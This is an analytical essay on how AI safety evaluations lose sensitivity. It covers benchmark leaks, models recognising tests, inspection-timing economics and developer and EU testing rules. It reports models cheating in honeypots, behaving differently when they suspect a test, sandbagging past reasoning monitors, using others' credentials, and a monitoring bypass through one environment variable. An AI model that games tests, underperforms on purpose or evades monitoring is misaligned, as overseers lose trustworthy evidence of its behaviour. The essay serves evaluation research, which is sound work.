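The best-known evidence from image recognition suggests that models had adapted little to the tests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each gain on the old test set went with a larger gain on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the gains on the new ones should have been smaller.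 Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

The theory describes how much a developer could learn from the scores, and most developers learn far less. This is somewhat reassuring for a weekly suite, but image classifiers were trained on a fixed set that didn't contain the test images, whereas companies now also train their models on problems much like those in their tests.

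OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the model it released in September, describes using the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, to both train and test the model. Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hide instructions in text the model reads, up from 96.23% for the previous model. OpenAI retired two older tests of this kind because recent models had saturated them. For its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's refusals), it took half of the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training. This sensible precaution makes Astra's high refusal rates on the whole set better evidence that it resists jailbreaks.

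The same set is also biased against earlier models, because the attackers wrote the prompts to defeat them. Those models look worse on it than they would on attacks that weren't designed against them. A company that turns every fault its specialists find into a new prompt will see the same effect. Its next model may look improved just because the test suite contains the last model's failures.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a developer has trained towards its tests. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, an opinion piece that mostly criticises OpenAI, also calls for third parties to confirm that Anthropic keeps its alignment tests out of its training.

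### When the answers leak

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from real repairs to 12 open-source Python projects. A model has to fix a bug, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI helped create the set in August 2024 and used it to track its models' coding ability. It stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 after an audit, which it describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

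To look for leaks, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had access to the solutions, so a separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed them. For some problems, all three models could reproduce the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the task. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the code word for word.

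The audit also found faults in the benchmark. OpenAI picked 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. In 59.4% of these problems, the tests or the description were so flawed that even an excellent programmer would probably fail. Some tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that it didn't specify.

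These flaws make a leak more useful to a model, though they aren't a form of adaptation because they were there from the start. About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the set, were flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Near 83.6%, a model gains mainly by knowing what the hidden tests require. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which account for 6.2 percentage points. In one case, its reasoning drew on release notes that included the missing requirement.

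OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leak added overall. On its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, also rates it as flawed.

Frequent testing contributed little to this leak. The bugs and their fixes were public before the benchmark existed, and the models probably learned them from ordinary training data. A company that keeps its prompts private avoids most of the problem, although each run on another company's servers gives that company a copy of the prompts.

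The effect of leaked test answers depends on what the test measures. In a reliability test, a leak can keep a model's score high even after its reliability declines, which makes the test less sensitive. In a test for a dangerous skill, a high score signals danger, so a leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is and causes false alarms.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The best models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A model that scores 80.3% must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes, so the score doesn't prove that tasks leaked. The February audit had also found some leaked tasks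 in SWE-bench Pro, but fewer and less serious ones.

### How often do models recognise a test?

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that this rate had risen from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the head of Apollo adds that some of the training meant to make o3 behave better at least doubled its awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 20% to 80% during its training.

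Newer models continue the trend. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo found awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, says that OpenAI's next system card describes more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) cites work by Neo Research showing that Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise tests.

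These counts are lower bounds, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models can learn about evaluations during training and then act more safely without mentioning that they are being tested. A leaked description of how testers work may therefore do harm even if no test answers leak.

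Anthropic therefore also looks at its models' internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness* (hugobowne) reports that, in its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of conversations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used a stricter-sounding measure that counts only cases where awareness seems to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the result as 43%, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI judge assigned these scores, and they can't be compared directly with the 29% or with counts of written remarks.

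Li and colleagues instead asked models directly. They showed 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, with questions such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

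Asking a model whether a session is an evaluation prompts it to think about evaluations, so the results show what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted. Models also often mistake real use for evaluations. In a separate comparison of real coding sessions, every model judged those produced by Claude Opus 4.5 to be the most like real use, but the models still called them evaluations 41% of the time on average. The averages were 53% for sessions produced by GPT models and 60% for those produced by Gemini models.

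A released model usually remembers nothing between test runs, so running the same suite every week doesn't teach it to recognise the suite. Recognition improves when a new version is released. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that a test environment can seem realistic to one generation of models and artificial to the next. New faults also appear with updates, so a test can get worse just when it has more to detect. The test sensitivity that a team measured on the old version may not hold for the new one.

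### Does recognition change behaviour?

A model that recognises a test but behaves as usual does the tester no harm. OpenAI's Astra card calls any reasoning about grading or monitoring "metagaming", and reserves "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the test was meant to show.

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate *u* when it doesn't suspect a test and at a rate *v* when it does, and that it recognises a share *a* of the test runs. The test then measures

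*av* + (1 − *a*)*u*,

which is too low by *a*(*u* − *v*) if users never arouse the suspicion. Most published figures are estimates of *a*. An experiment has to change the model's belief about being tested to learn whether *u* and *v* differ.

Apollo and OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, covert actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about testing from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests.

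Anthropic found something similar when it changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activations to suppress awareness. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made the model more likely in some cases to misbehave in honeypots, which are planted opportunities to do something wrong.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried the reverse with two of Anthropic's models. A single added sentence told the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. In a honeypot where it could cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. At a rate of 34%, a tester needs eight independent attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the model cheat. At 7% it takes 42. If the model recognised half of the tests, the measured rate would be about 20%. peralice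 did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the comparison covers one environment.

Other studies find that evaluation awareness has little or no effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of 25 models in which only five complied with requests at noticeably different rates depending on whether they thought they were being observed. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that even awareness the models wrote down had a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that every model it examined distinguishes tests from real use internally, but this need not affect what the model does. However, *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* describes work by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute in which remarks about testing inflated the measured safety of open-weight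 models. The effect probably varies considerably between models and tests, and the case of Fable 5.2 suggests that it can appear from one version to the next.

Models that recognise a test can also behave worse in it than in real use. In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations from real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and that they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% in real use.

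The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for an attack. The researchers studied only six models and matched test cases to real ones only roughly, so other differences between the two settings may explain part of the gap.

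The gap differed by up to 27 points from one model to another, so an update could shift the Monday suite's score by that much while behaviour towards users stayed the same. A constant gap would hardly matter, because the suite compares a model with its own earlier results. OpenAI notes that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test remained useful for ranking them.

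Anthropic has also produced a model that behaves worse when it can see that it is being graded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. In ordinary conversations, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape its environment. It would do both once it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and could see the grader. A tester who used only ordinary conversations would have missed this fault.

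### Do thorough evaluations wear more slowly?

Each decision based on an evaluation reduces its sensitivity, so infrequent use helps a thorough evaluation stay sensitive. If the specialists' evaluation and the Monday suite both lost 10% of their sensitivity per use, the specialists' sensitivity would fall from 95% to 77% in a year, and the suite's from 20% to less than 0.1%. Assuming equal losses favors the specialists, because a long report on what they did reveals far more than a single score. If each report halved their sensitivity, it would fall to 24% after the same two evaluations.

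Evaluators can redesign a thorough evaluation each time they run it, unlike a fixed test suite. OpenAI now automates some of this work with auditor agents, which change the task after each response and try again. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. OpenAI turns such findings into fixed tests, which can replace prompts that are no longer useful.

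Recognition is where the thorough evaluation may do worse. A single question can look exactly like one from a user, but a four-week exercise needs invented companies, files and tool responses that have to agree with one another. Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of containing an inconsistency that the model notices. A one-step test gives itself away 1% of the time, and a task of 200 steps

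1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%

of the time. Li and colleagues cite an earlier study by Needham and colleagues whose results fit this. Its best models scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use overall, and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Short tests aren't safe either, since many consist of exam questions that few users would ask. Three leading models judged most of the benchmark transcripts in Li and colleagues' study to be evaluations.

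OpenAI tested Astra on a honeypot made from some of its hardest hacking problems, to which it had added a second, forbidden way to score. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried the forbidden way most of the time, and Astra never did. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that in at least half of the runs, Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. Astra's clean record could mean that it was better behaved or that it recognized the test. OpenAI later added to the system card that an absence of failures does not establish reliability.

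A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report says that models might do this on instruction or of their own accord, and that they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform and avoid detection, its monitors of the model's reasoning failed to detect the underperformance. Better tools, longer tasks and more runs of a weekly suite don't help when a model is deliberately underperforming.

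Specialists can read a model's reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. With enough access, they can also suppress that awareness and repeat the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But cheema notes that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes almost nothing about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator no longer trusted its own results. An automated suite that scored only the answers would have ignored those mentions and recorded a pass.

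## Do unpredictable tests restore what adaptation takes away?

A tester can try to recover lost sensitivity by making a test harder to anticipate, for instance with random dates or new questions. Unpredictable tests might also deter people from breaking the rules. Economists study this deterrence as a game between an inspector and someone who gains from a violation.

Suppose a supplier runs the company's model on its own computers and could save $10,000 a week by secretly serving a compressed version that makes more mistakes. If the company finds out, the supplier loses $90,000. Call the gain *g* and the loss *d*. The company runs a test in any given week with probability *p*, and the test catches a swap with sensitivity *s*, so the supplier's expected profit from a week of cheating is

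(1 − *ps*)*g* − *psd*.

Cheating doesn't pay when

*ps* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *d*),

which is 10% here. A test with 10% sensitivity that runs every week therefore deters the supplier as well as a perfect test that runs in one week out of ten, chosen at random. If the supplier stood to lose only $10,000, the threshold would be 50%. The perfect test would then have to run every other week on average, and the cheap test would need seven independent runs a week.

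Each test requires keeping a different fact from the supplier. The supplier mustn't know when the perfect test will run, or it will serve the full model that week and cheat in the others. The cheap test runs every week, so its timing doesn't matter, but the supplier mustn't know which compression methods it misses. If the test reliably detects one method in ten and never detects the rest, a supplier who knows this will choose one of the other nine and run no risk of being caught.

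Real monitoring systems can have gaps like this. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR found that changing one environment variable, a software setting, relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

Deterrence also weakens if the supplier can recognise some of the tests. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of them and serves the full model during those. When it notices nothing unusual, the probability that a test is running anyway is *p*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *pa*). To keep this probability at 10%, the company has to run the perfect test in 18% of weeks if the supplier recognises half of the tests, and in 53% if it recognises nine in ten.

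### Fixed dates or random dates?

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) models a firm whose quality switches between high and low. Effort makes high quality more likely, but only an inspection reveals the quality to the public. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high. The regulator wants the firm to always make a full effort, and may also value information about its quality.

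If the regulator cares only about the firm's effort, the best policy is to keep the chance of inspection constant, however recent the last one was. Fixed dates give the firm a strong reason to make an effort just before an inspection but a weak one just after. If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better, because a random inspection may come soon after the last one, when the regulator has little left to learn.

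When both matter, the best policy is a mixture. After each inspection, the firm gets a fixed "holiday" from inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms right away and puts the rest in a pool, where each faces a constant chance of inspection.

A company that wants to know whether its model has gained a dangerous capability mostly needs information, which favours fixed dates. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which random dates nearly doubled the delay for blind-spot faults. Random dates suit a company that mostly needs to give its supplier an incentive to keep to a contract.

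The best timing also depends on what happens if a violator isn't inspected for a while. Suppose a bank faces a steady 10% monthly risk of collapse once its managers stop controlling its risks. An inspection fixed for month 12 would come before the collapse only 30% of the time. A random inspection with the same average wait would come first 45% of the time, because it might come early. Random inspections therefore deter carelessness more, for the same number of inspections of a well-run bank.

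The argument reverses for research that ends with a breakthrough. Suppose a hard-working researcher has a 10% chance of finishing the project each month, and an idle one never finishes. The idle researcher will still be there when the inspector comes, whether the date is fixed or random. The hard-working one will often have finished by then, which saves the inspector a visit. For the hard-working researcher, the first visit is necessary 30% of the time with a fixed date in month 12 and 45% of the time with a random date, so the fixed date requires fewer visits and deters idleness just as well.

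Keeping an AI system's safety filters working is more like running the bank, which is a reason to check them at random. However, inspections that can miss a violation shouldn't come too close together, because little new evidence builds up between them and a violator who has just passed one will probably pass the next. Fixed dates may then be best even for the bank, unless carelessness makes a collapse much more likely. If it does, the best schedule has a period without inspections after each one, followed by inspections at random dates.

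Random inspections also require the inspector to commit to carrying them out. If everyone complies, each inspection looks like a waste of money, but skipping inspections removes the reason to comply.

### What happened in the field

Inspections of US nursing homes are usually unannounced, but homes can often guess roughly when the next one is due. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection and increase it as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that making inspections unpredictable would increase effort as much as holding 12% more of them, with little loss of information. That is a useful gain, but a regulator that could afford to double the number of inspections would probably gain more by doing so.

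Frequent checks can also teach people how to avoid them. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes an experiment with fish vendors in Chile who sold hake illegally. Vendors hid their fish about 3.5 times as often under frequent, predictable inspections as under any other combination of frequency and predictability. Under predictable schedules, freezing the fish, another way around the rules, rose from 7.2% to 10% over the month. The Monday suite is both frequent and predictable, so a supplier would have many chances to learn its schedule.

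The clearest evidence on unpredictability comes from a randomised trial of drunk-driving checkpoints in the Indian state of Rajasthan, reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024). The trial covered 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Some stations held all their checkpoints at the best location, on the best day of the week. Others rotated them among the three best locations on random days, and a control group held almost none. The first two groups ran one to three checkpoints a week for one to three months.

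During the campaign and the following 90 days, accidents at night fell by 17% and deaths at night by 25%, averaged over all stations with checkpoints. Most of the improvement came from rotation. Where checkpoints rotated, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the evidence for the fall in deaths is weaker. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. (The paper's abstract gives the 17% and 25% as the effects of rotating checkpoints, but its main text gives them as the average for both kinds.)

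At the fixed locations, police caught fewer drunk drivers per night the more often they set up a checkpoint, probably because many drivers had changed their route. At the rotating locations, more frequent checks didn't reduce the number caught per night. A police chief who saw only the arrest figures from the fixed locations could have mistakenly concluded that drunk driving was falling. A company that sees fewer and fewer flags from an old test suite could make the same mistake.

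When police finally set up a checkpoint at every station's second-best location, they caught 32% fewer drunk drivers in areas with fixed checkpoints than in control areas, and 63% fewer in areas with rotating checkpoints, so drivers hadn't simply moved to the next road. Rotation changed both the place and the day, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from covering three roads instead of one.

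Surprise isn't always worth the loss of focus. Banerjee and colleagues used their results to simulate other campaigns. Drivers in Rajasthan had little idea how intensively the police would check, so the best campaign lasted about 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking all the roads. If drivers had known from the start how intense and long police campaigns are, the best campaign would have lasted only 20 days, with 90% of the checkpoints on the most popular road.

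### Surprise ends when the inspector arrives

US hospitals get no warning of their accreditation inspections, which take place every 18 to 36 months (Miller, *Under Scrutiny*, Harvard Medical School). But once the inspectors arrive, everyone knows they are there. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the three weeks before and after, using records from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It covered 244,787 admissions in inspection weeks and 1,462,339 in the others.

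Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the rest. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.22), or roughly 290 fewer deaths among patients admitted in inspection weeks. In major teaching hospitals, the adjusted gap was 0.38 points. To check whether chance could explain the overall result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times. The real fall in deaths was larger than in 99.5% of the shuffles.

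The inspectors therefore saw hospitals in a slightly better week than usual, even though nobody had time to prepare. The improvement soon faded, so the possibility of a surprise visit didn't keep hospitals at their best all year. That possibility may still have raised their usual standard, but we can't tell from the study, because it had no comparison group of hospitals that knew their inspection dates in advance.

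The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in infections or other safety measures that inspectors check, and suggest that staff were generally more careful because people were watching. If so, a checklist of those measures would not have shown the improvement.

### The test that cars could recognise

Car makers have defeated tests without knowing their dates. US regulators measured the emissions of new cars in a laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the test from signals such as steering wheel position and turned the emission controls up. On the road, the software turned them down again. Gal (2024) reports in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* that the cars then emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the US limit.

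Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected when a car was running on the test rollers. More laboratory tests would not have exposed the cheating, even if they had been unannounced.

The discovery came from a much less standardised test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, while the third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. Regulators then ran more tests, in the laboratory and on the road, and the company admitted the deception in September 2015. Gal counts 8.5 million recalled cars in Europe alone.

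Road tests are less precise than laboratory tests, since hills, traffic and weather all affect emissions. That variation could have hidden a small violation. The researchers needed only a few cars because emissions on the road and in the laboratory differed so much.

### Making AI tests harder to recognise

An AI model is in a similar position to the software in those cars. It has no information about the company's testing schedule, but it can detect that a prompt resembles an exam question, and testing on random dates doesn't remove such clues.

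Private questions solve a different problem by keeping developers from fitting their systems to the test. Gal describes how machine-learning competitions do this by dividing their data into a public set for building systems, a hidden set for the running leaderboard, and another hidden set for the final result. The company could do something similar with the Monday suite, but if the private pool is too small, suppliers will eventually see most of it. If the suite draws 500 prompts at random each week from a pool of 10,000, a supplier that records them will have seen about 74% of the pool after 26 weeks.

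Using each prompt only once avoids this, but the company would need 13,000 prompts for half a year and could no longer compare answers to the same questions from week to week. A compromise is to keep 100 prompts fixed and replace the other 400 every week. If the score on the fixed prompts rises while the score on equally difficult new ones stays the same, the model has probably adapted to the suite.

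New and private prompts keep answers from leaking, but a model can still recognise that a new prompt is a test. There seems to be little published evidence that secrecy alone lowers evaluation awareness. The evidence is better for tests built from real use.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI builds such tests. The company takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user message. The model being tested then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for problems. Since the prompts come from real users, they contain few of the usual signs of a test.

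The researchers applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They estimate that models showed far less evaluation awareness in these tests than in traditional ones, and a similar amount to real use. This was true both of how often a model recognised an evaluation and of how often it reasoned about grading or monitoring.

The tests also predicted behaviour after release fairly well. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. When a kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the new tests predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But they were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of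 the 20 kinds, and no more accurate on average.

Their worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error probably arose because the test didn't perfectly reproduce the model's tools and other working conditions. If it had, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This weakness is important for AI agents because they depend heavily on tools.

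A test based on real use works well as a weekly probe because it is cheap enough to repeat with each update and new conversations keep it fresh. But it can find only what users' conversations bring out. The researchers aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least about 0.003% of replies. A tester needs about 100,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at that minimum rate even once. OpenAI still considers traditional evaluations better for risks that are rare but severe.

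Outside testers usually can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The predictions were weaker but still informative. Public chats may also end up in a model's training data, so outsiders who use them have to watch for leaks again.

Ivanov, who builds tests for scheming, says he made some of them indistinguishable from real use. He also argues that models don't need to believe every conversation is real, as long as they can't tell tests from real use. If a model suspects a test as often when it talks to users as when it is being tested, its behaviour in the test is still informative.

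### Can anyone deter a model?

Deterrence makes sense for a developer because its managers know that inspections can happen, have something to lose, and can change what the company does. Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed schedule gives a developer time to select documents or influence how staff behave, while the possibility of a spot check encourages good practice all year. But inspectors need vetting and secure equipment, and a surprise visit might interrupt a large training run, so developers may not agree to such visits voluntarily.

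Charnock and colleagues would prefer to have evaluators work inside the company permanently, which removes the question of timing. If people behave better while someone is watching, as the hospital study suggests, permanent evaluators might make a week's improvement last. But staff could get used to them, and the evaluators could grow too close to the people they assess.

The inspection formula applies to a model most directly during training. Suppose a monitor reviews a share *p* of the training tasks and catches cheating in them with sensitivity *s*. Cheating raises the model's reward by *g* if it goes undetected and lowers it by *d* if it is caught. On average, training makes cheating more common only if *ps* is below *g*/(*g* + *d*). This is the same condition as the supplier's, and it holds even if the model doesn't plan ahead or fear getting caught.

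But training also reinforces any form of cheating that the monitor can't detect. If the reviewed tasks look different from the rest, the model may learn to cheat only on tasks that won't be reviewed. A penalty can therefore teach the model to evade detection instead of to be honest, unless the monitor's misses are random and the reviewed tasks look like all the others.

A released model usually remembers nothing of earlier tests, so failing one can't make it more careful afterwards. It can still respond to what it learned about testing during training, or to signs of a test in the conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated less when told in the prompt that it was in a benchmark, which looks a little like deterrence. But other models have behaved worse in tests than in real use. No published experiment seems to have changed how often a model is tested and then measured its behaviour with users.

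Even if a model weighs the risk of detection, the tester doesn't control what the model stands to gain or lose. A company can write a penalty into a supplier's contract but may not know what would work as a penalty for a model. If one undetected violation were worth 99 times as much to the model as it would lose by being caught, tests would have to catch at least 99% of attempts to deter it. Occasional checks would therefore deter least where a single success could do lasting harm.

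## How do developers and regulators combine the two today?

The largest AI developers mostly test their models under written rules that they drew up themselves or signed voluntarily. Most of these rules pair a cheap test with a thorough one, but they differ in what triggers the thorough one.

### OpenAI's screen before each release

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI defines High and Critical capability levels in each area. Before releasing a covered model, it runs automated scalable evaluations, which measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability. Each evaluation has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached one of the levels.

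The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has or hasn't reached a level, or ask for a deep dive, which may involve attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators. OpenAI describes deep dives as periodic but sets no interval. If all the automated scores stay below their thresholds, the group may make its decision without a deep dive.

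A dangerous capability that the automated tests can't reveal may never lead to a deep dive, as in the escalation programme described earlier. But OpenAI's automated tests are probably more sensitive than the Monday suite, because the company aims to run its evaluations at the model's most capable settings, with the best available tools, on a version that almost never refuses.

The rules cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, much more capable agents that only its staff use, and large changes to how customers can use an existing model. They cover a small update only if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Someone has to test the update to notice such a gain, so an update that brings one could be wrongly exempted if nobody runs the suite on it.

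In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written to meet European and Californian rules, and called the older framework its "foundation". Under the new framework, low scores on some automated tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but high scores don't prove that the model has it. A test used this way needs high sensitivity above all, because a miss lets a dangerous model through, while a false alarm only leads to a closer look.

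OpenAI was rewriting the older framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But it still applied the 2025 version when it rated its Astra model in September. Who does the work is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

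### Two levels of testing in the EU Code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet them. The experts who led the drafting expected these duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points themselves and justify them in a document for the EU's AI Office. A trigger can be a date, an amount of training computation or a stage of development. It can also be a change in who has access to the model, which tools it has, or how much computation it can use to answer.

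The lighter tests may be automated, and they may omit most of what makes an evaluation thorough:

- checks that the results are accurate, reproducible and a good guide to real use
- state-of-the-art efforts to draw out the model's full ability and to prevent deliberate underperformance
- attacks on the model's safeguards
- a qualified team with enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days
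- independent outside evaluators.

A full assessment must include all of these, with some exceptions for outside evaluators. The company must carry one out before the model goes on sale, and again if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons could include further training, new tools, a near miss, or a better method of testing. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report, based on a full assessment, at least every six months.

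Twenty business days every half-year is almost exactly the schedule of the specialists in the earlier example. The Code improves on that schedule by requiring an extra assessment before a major update, so a fault introduced on 1 February can be found before July. The company can reuse any parts of its previous assessment that still apply, which reduces the work but can mean missing the same fault again.

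A company can also skip the six-monthly report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model will go on sale within a month. But the company will learn of an unplanned change mainly through its lighter tests and monitoring. If these miss the change, the company may skip the full assessment that could have found it.

Another exception lets a company replace part of a thorough evaluation with lightweight benchmarks of general and dangerous abilities. A model can count as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher on these benchmarks than an already assessed model. The company must also allow for measurement error, foresee no new way for the model to cause serious harm, and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The company then needs neither outside evaluators nor the six-monthly report. This seems reasonable for a smaller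 model built the same way as its predecessor, but less so for a model that may be deliberately underperforming.

Companies must report serious incidents to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so the deadlines don't limit how long the company can take to find out.

### Testing as training progresses

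Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tied their tests to the growth of a model's training. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a preliminary assessment determined whether a model needed a comprehensive one. A model needed one if automated tests in risky areas showed progress equivalent to a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation adjusted for better methods), or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Anthropic measured those six months by the calendar, so even a model that showed no progress on the automated tests would eventually get a comprehensive assessment.

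Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around two kinds of document, Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

Google DeepMind said in 2024 that it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its "early-warning evaluations" raise an alert before a model reaches a dangerous level, to allow for any improvement before the next test.

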